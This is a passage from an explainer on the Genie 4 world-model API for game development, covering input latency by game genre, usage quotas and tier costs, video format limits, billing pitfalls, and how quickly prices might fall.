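The methods differ, so small gaps between rows mean little. Genie 4's shortest delay is close to that of a slow console game or a game streamed from the cloud, and its longest is three times as long.

How much the delay matters depends on the genre. *Latency and Player Actions in Online Games* (Claypool and Claypool, 2006) suggests limits for the network delay that players can tolerate: about 100 milliseconds for first-person shooters and racing games, 500 for third-person games, and 1,000 for strategy and building games seen from above. By those limits, Genie 4 is too slow for a shooter but fast enough for a role-playing game.

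That limit is probably too generous. In most online games, the player's own machine turns the camera at once and only other players' actions arrive late, but in a cloud game everything arrives late, including the camera movement. Mark Claypool and David Finkel tested cloud games in 2014 and found that delay harmed players about as much as in first-person games, whatever the point of view. Performance fell by up to 25 percent for each additional 100 milliseconds of delay. Like a cloud game, Genie 4 sends the player finished video, so the stricter limit for first-person games is likely to apply.

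In the flooded station, a character running at five metres a second covers between 1 and 2.5 metres before a key press takes effect. If the player presses "jump" at the edge of a bench, the character falls into the water before the jump registers. To judge the mood, the designer mostly needs to walk along the platform and look around, which would feel sluggish but possible.

Variation in the delay may be worse than the delay itself. Players can get used to a constant delay, and many music games let them measure their television's delay so the game can correct for it. But a fixed correction of 0.2 seconds doesn't help when the next press takes 0.5 seconds.

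Distance adds to the delay. Google currently runs Genie 4 for developers only in US data centres, and control reportedly becomes visibly jerky when the network round trip takes more than 150 milliseconds. A studio in London will usually be within that limit, but one in Mumbai often won't be. Buying a faster connection would hardly help, because most of the round-trip time is due to distance.

A text edit takes longer than a key press, but a designer who has typed "the lights fail" can easily wait two seconds. The same wait would be awkward in conversation with a character. Genie 4's API also doesn't accept live sound or video, so if a player spoke to the guard on the platform, the developer would have to turn the speech into text first, adding to the delay.

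### Quotas, picture format and the running meter

The Genie 4 API has no free tier. Its three paid tiers differ in how many sessions a developer can run at once and how many requests they can make per day. The last two columns assume that each request starts one full session.

| Tier | Sessions at once | Requests a day | Most play in a day | Most it could cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50 | 1 hour 40 minutes | $605 |
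| 2 | 5 | 250 | 8 hours 20 minutes | $3,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 1,000 | 33 hours 20 minutes | $12,096 |

The team of five designers would need Tier 2, both to work at the same time and to fit 100 sessions into a day. On Tier 1, the suitcase trial would take three days.

Even Tier 3, the top tier, is much too small for a public release. Only ten people could play at once, and if all ten places stayed full, the daily session limit would be reached after 3 hours and 20 minutes. A studio could use Tier 3 for a trade fair stand or a closed test with a few dozen players. These are the standard limits, and Google might agree to higher ones for a large customer.

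Genie 4's video is always widescreen, at 720p and 24 frames a second. Most one-handed phone games use an upright screen, which Genie 4 can't produce. A developer could crop an upright strip from the middle, but would still pay for the whole frame, and the view would be narrow and blurry.

Closing the browser tab doesn't immediately stop the charges. 凤凰网科技 reports that Genie 4 keeps generating, and Google keeps charging, until the developer's program calls `complete()` or `cancel()`. A designer who dislikes a world after 30 seconds has spent about $3, but if they only close the tab, the session could run to the two-minute limit and cost $12.10.

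A timer on the studio's own server can end any session that has received no key presses for about ten seconds. At ten cents a second, a forgotten session then costs about a dollar. This is safer than having the program send `cancel()` when the window closes, because the command never leaves the designer's computer if the browser crashes or the connection drops.

### How fast the price could fall

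The research group Epoch AI (2026) estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. On one test of PhD-level science, the cost of scoring 75 percent fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later.

If the price of Genie 4 fell at Epoch AI's average rate, an ordinary game's budget would soon cover ten hours of play. The second row of the table shows a slower fall, chosen only for comparison.

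| Yearly fall | Ten hours today | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | $3,629 | $279 | $21 |
| 3-fold | $3,629 | $1,210 | $403 |

The price of an hour of Genie 4 would fall to that of an hour of cloud gaming in just under three years at the faster rate, or almost seven at the slower one. The only API price for Genie 4 so far is from November 2026, and a single price isn't enough to show a trend.

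The price of generated worlds may well fall more slowly than Epoch AI's rate. That rate is for a fixed level of ability, such as a given test score, which a cheaper model can often reach a year later. Players, however, tend to compare a game with the current year's other games. Many console games run at 60 frames a second and aim for 4K, which has nine times as many pixels as 720p. If Genie 4's price grew in proportion to pixels and frames, matching those games would cost 22.5 times as much, and a year of 13-fold savings would not offset the increase.

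A world model has to produce 24 frames for every second of play, so all the savings have to come from making each frame more cheaply, whereas a language model can also save money by giving a shorter answer. Longer sessions raise the cost of each frame if the model has to draw on more of the past.

Live play also rules out some of the usual ways to save money. Google charges half price for Gemini 4 when a customer can wait for the answer, and 80 percent extra for priority. A player can't wait, because the next frame is due in 42 milliseconds. Google may also find it harder to share one chip among many players than among many people asking for text, though it hasn't published how many sessions one chip can run.

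There are also reasons to expect costs to fall quickly. World models are new, and engineers have had little time to make them efficient. GameNGen needed just one chip for live play in 2024, although it could only generate DOOM. Google nearly halved the price of Veo 3 within about two months of offering it to developers.

Price and speed figures for rival world models are scarce and hard to compare. The startup Odyssey, which released a rough form of explorable live video in May 2025, put its running costs at $1 to $2 per user per hour and said it could generate up to 30 frames a second. Genie 4, at $363 an hour, costs at least 180 times as much. Part of that gap reflects a much better picture, along with sound and text edits. Another part may be profit, because Odyssey's figure is what it paid for computers, while Google's is what it charges customers. If much of Google's price is profit,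 a serious competitor could bring it down without any advance in the technology.
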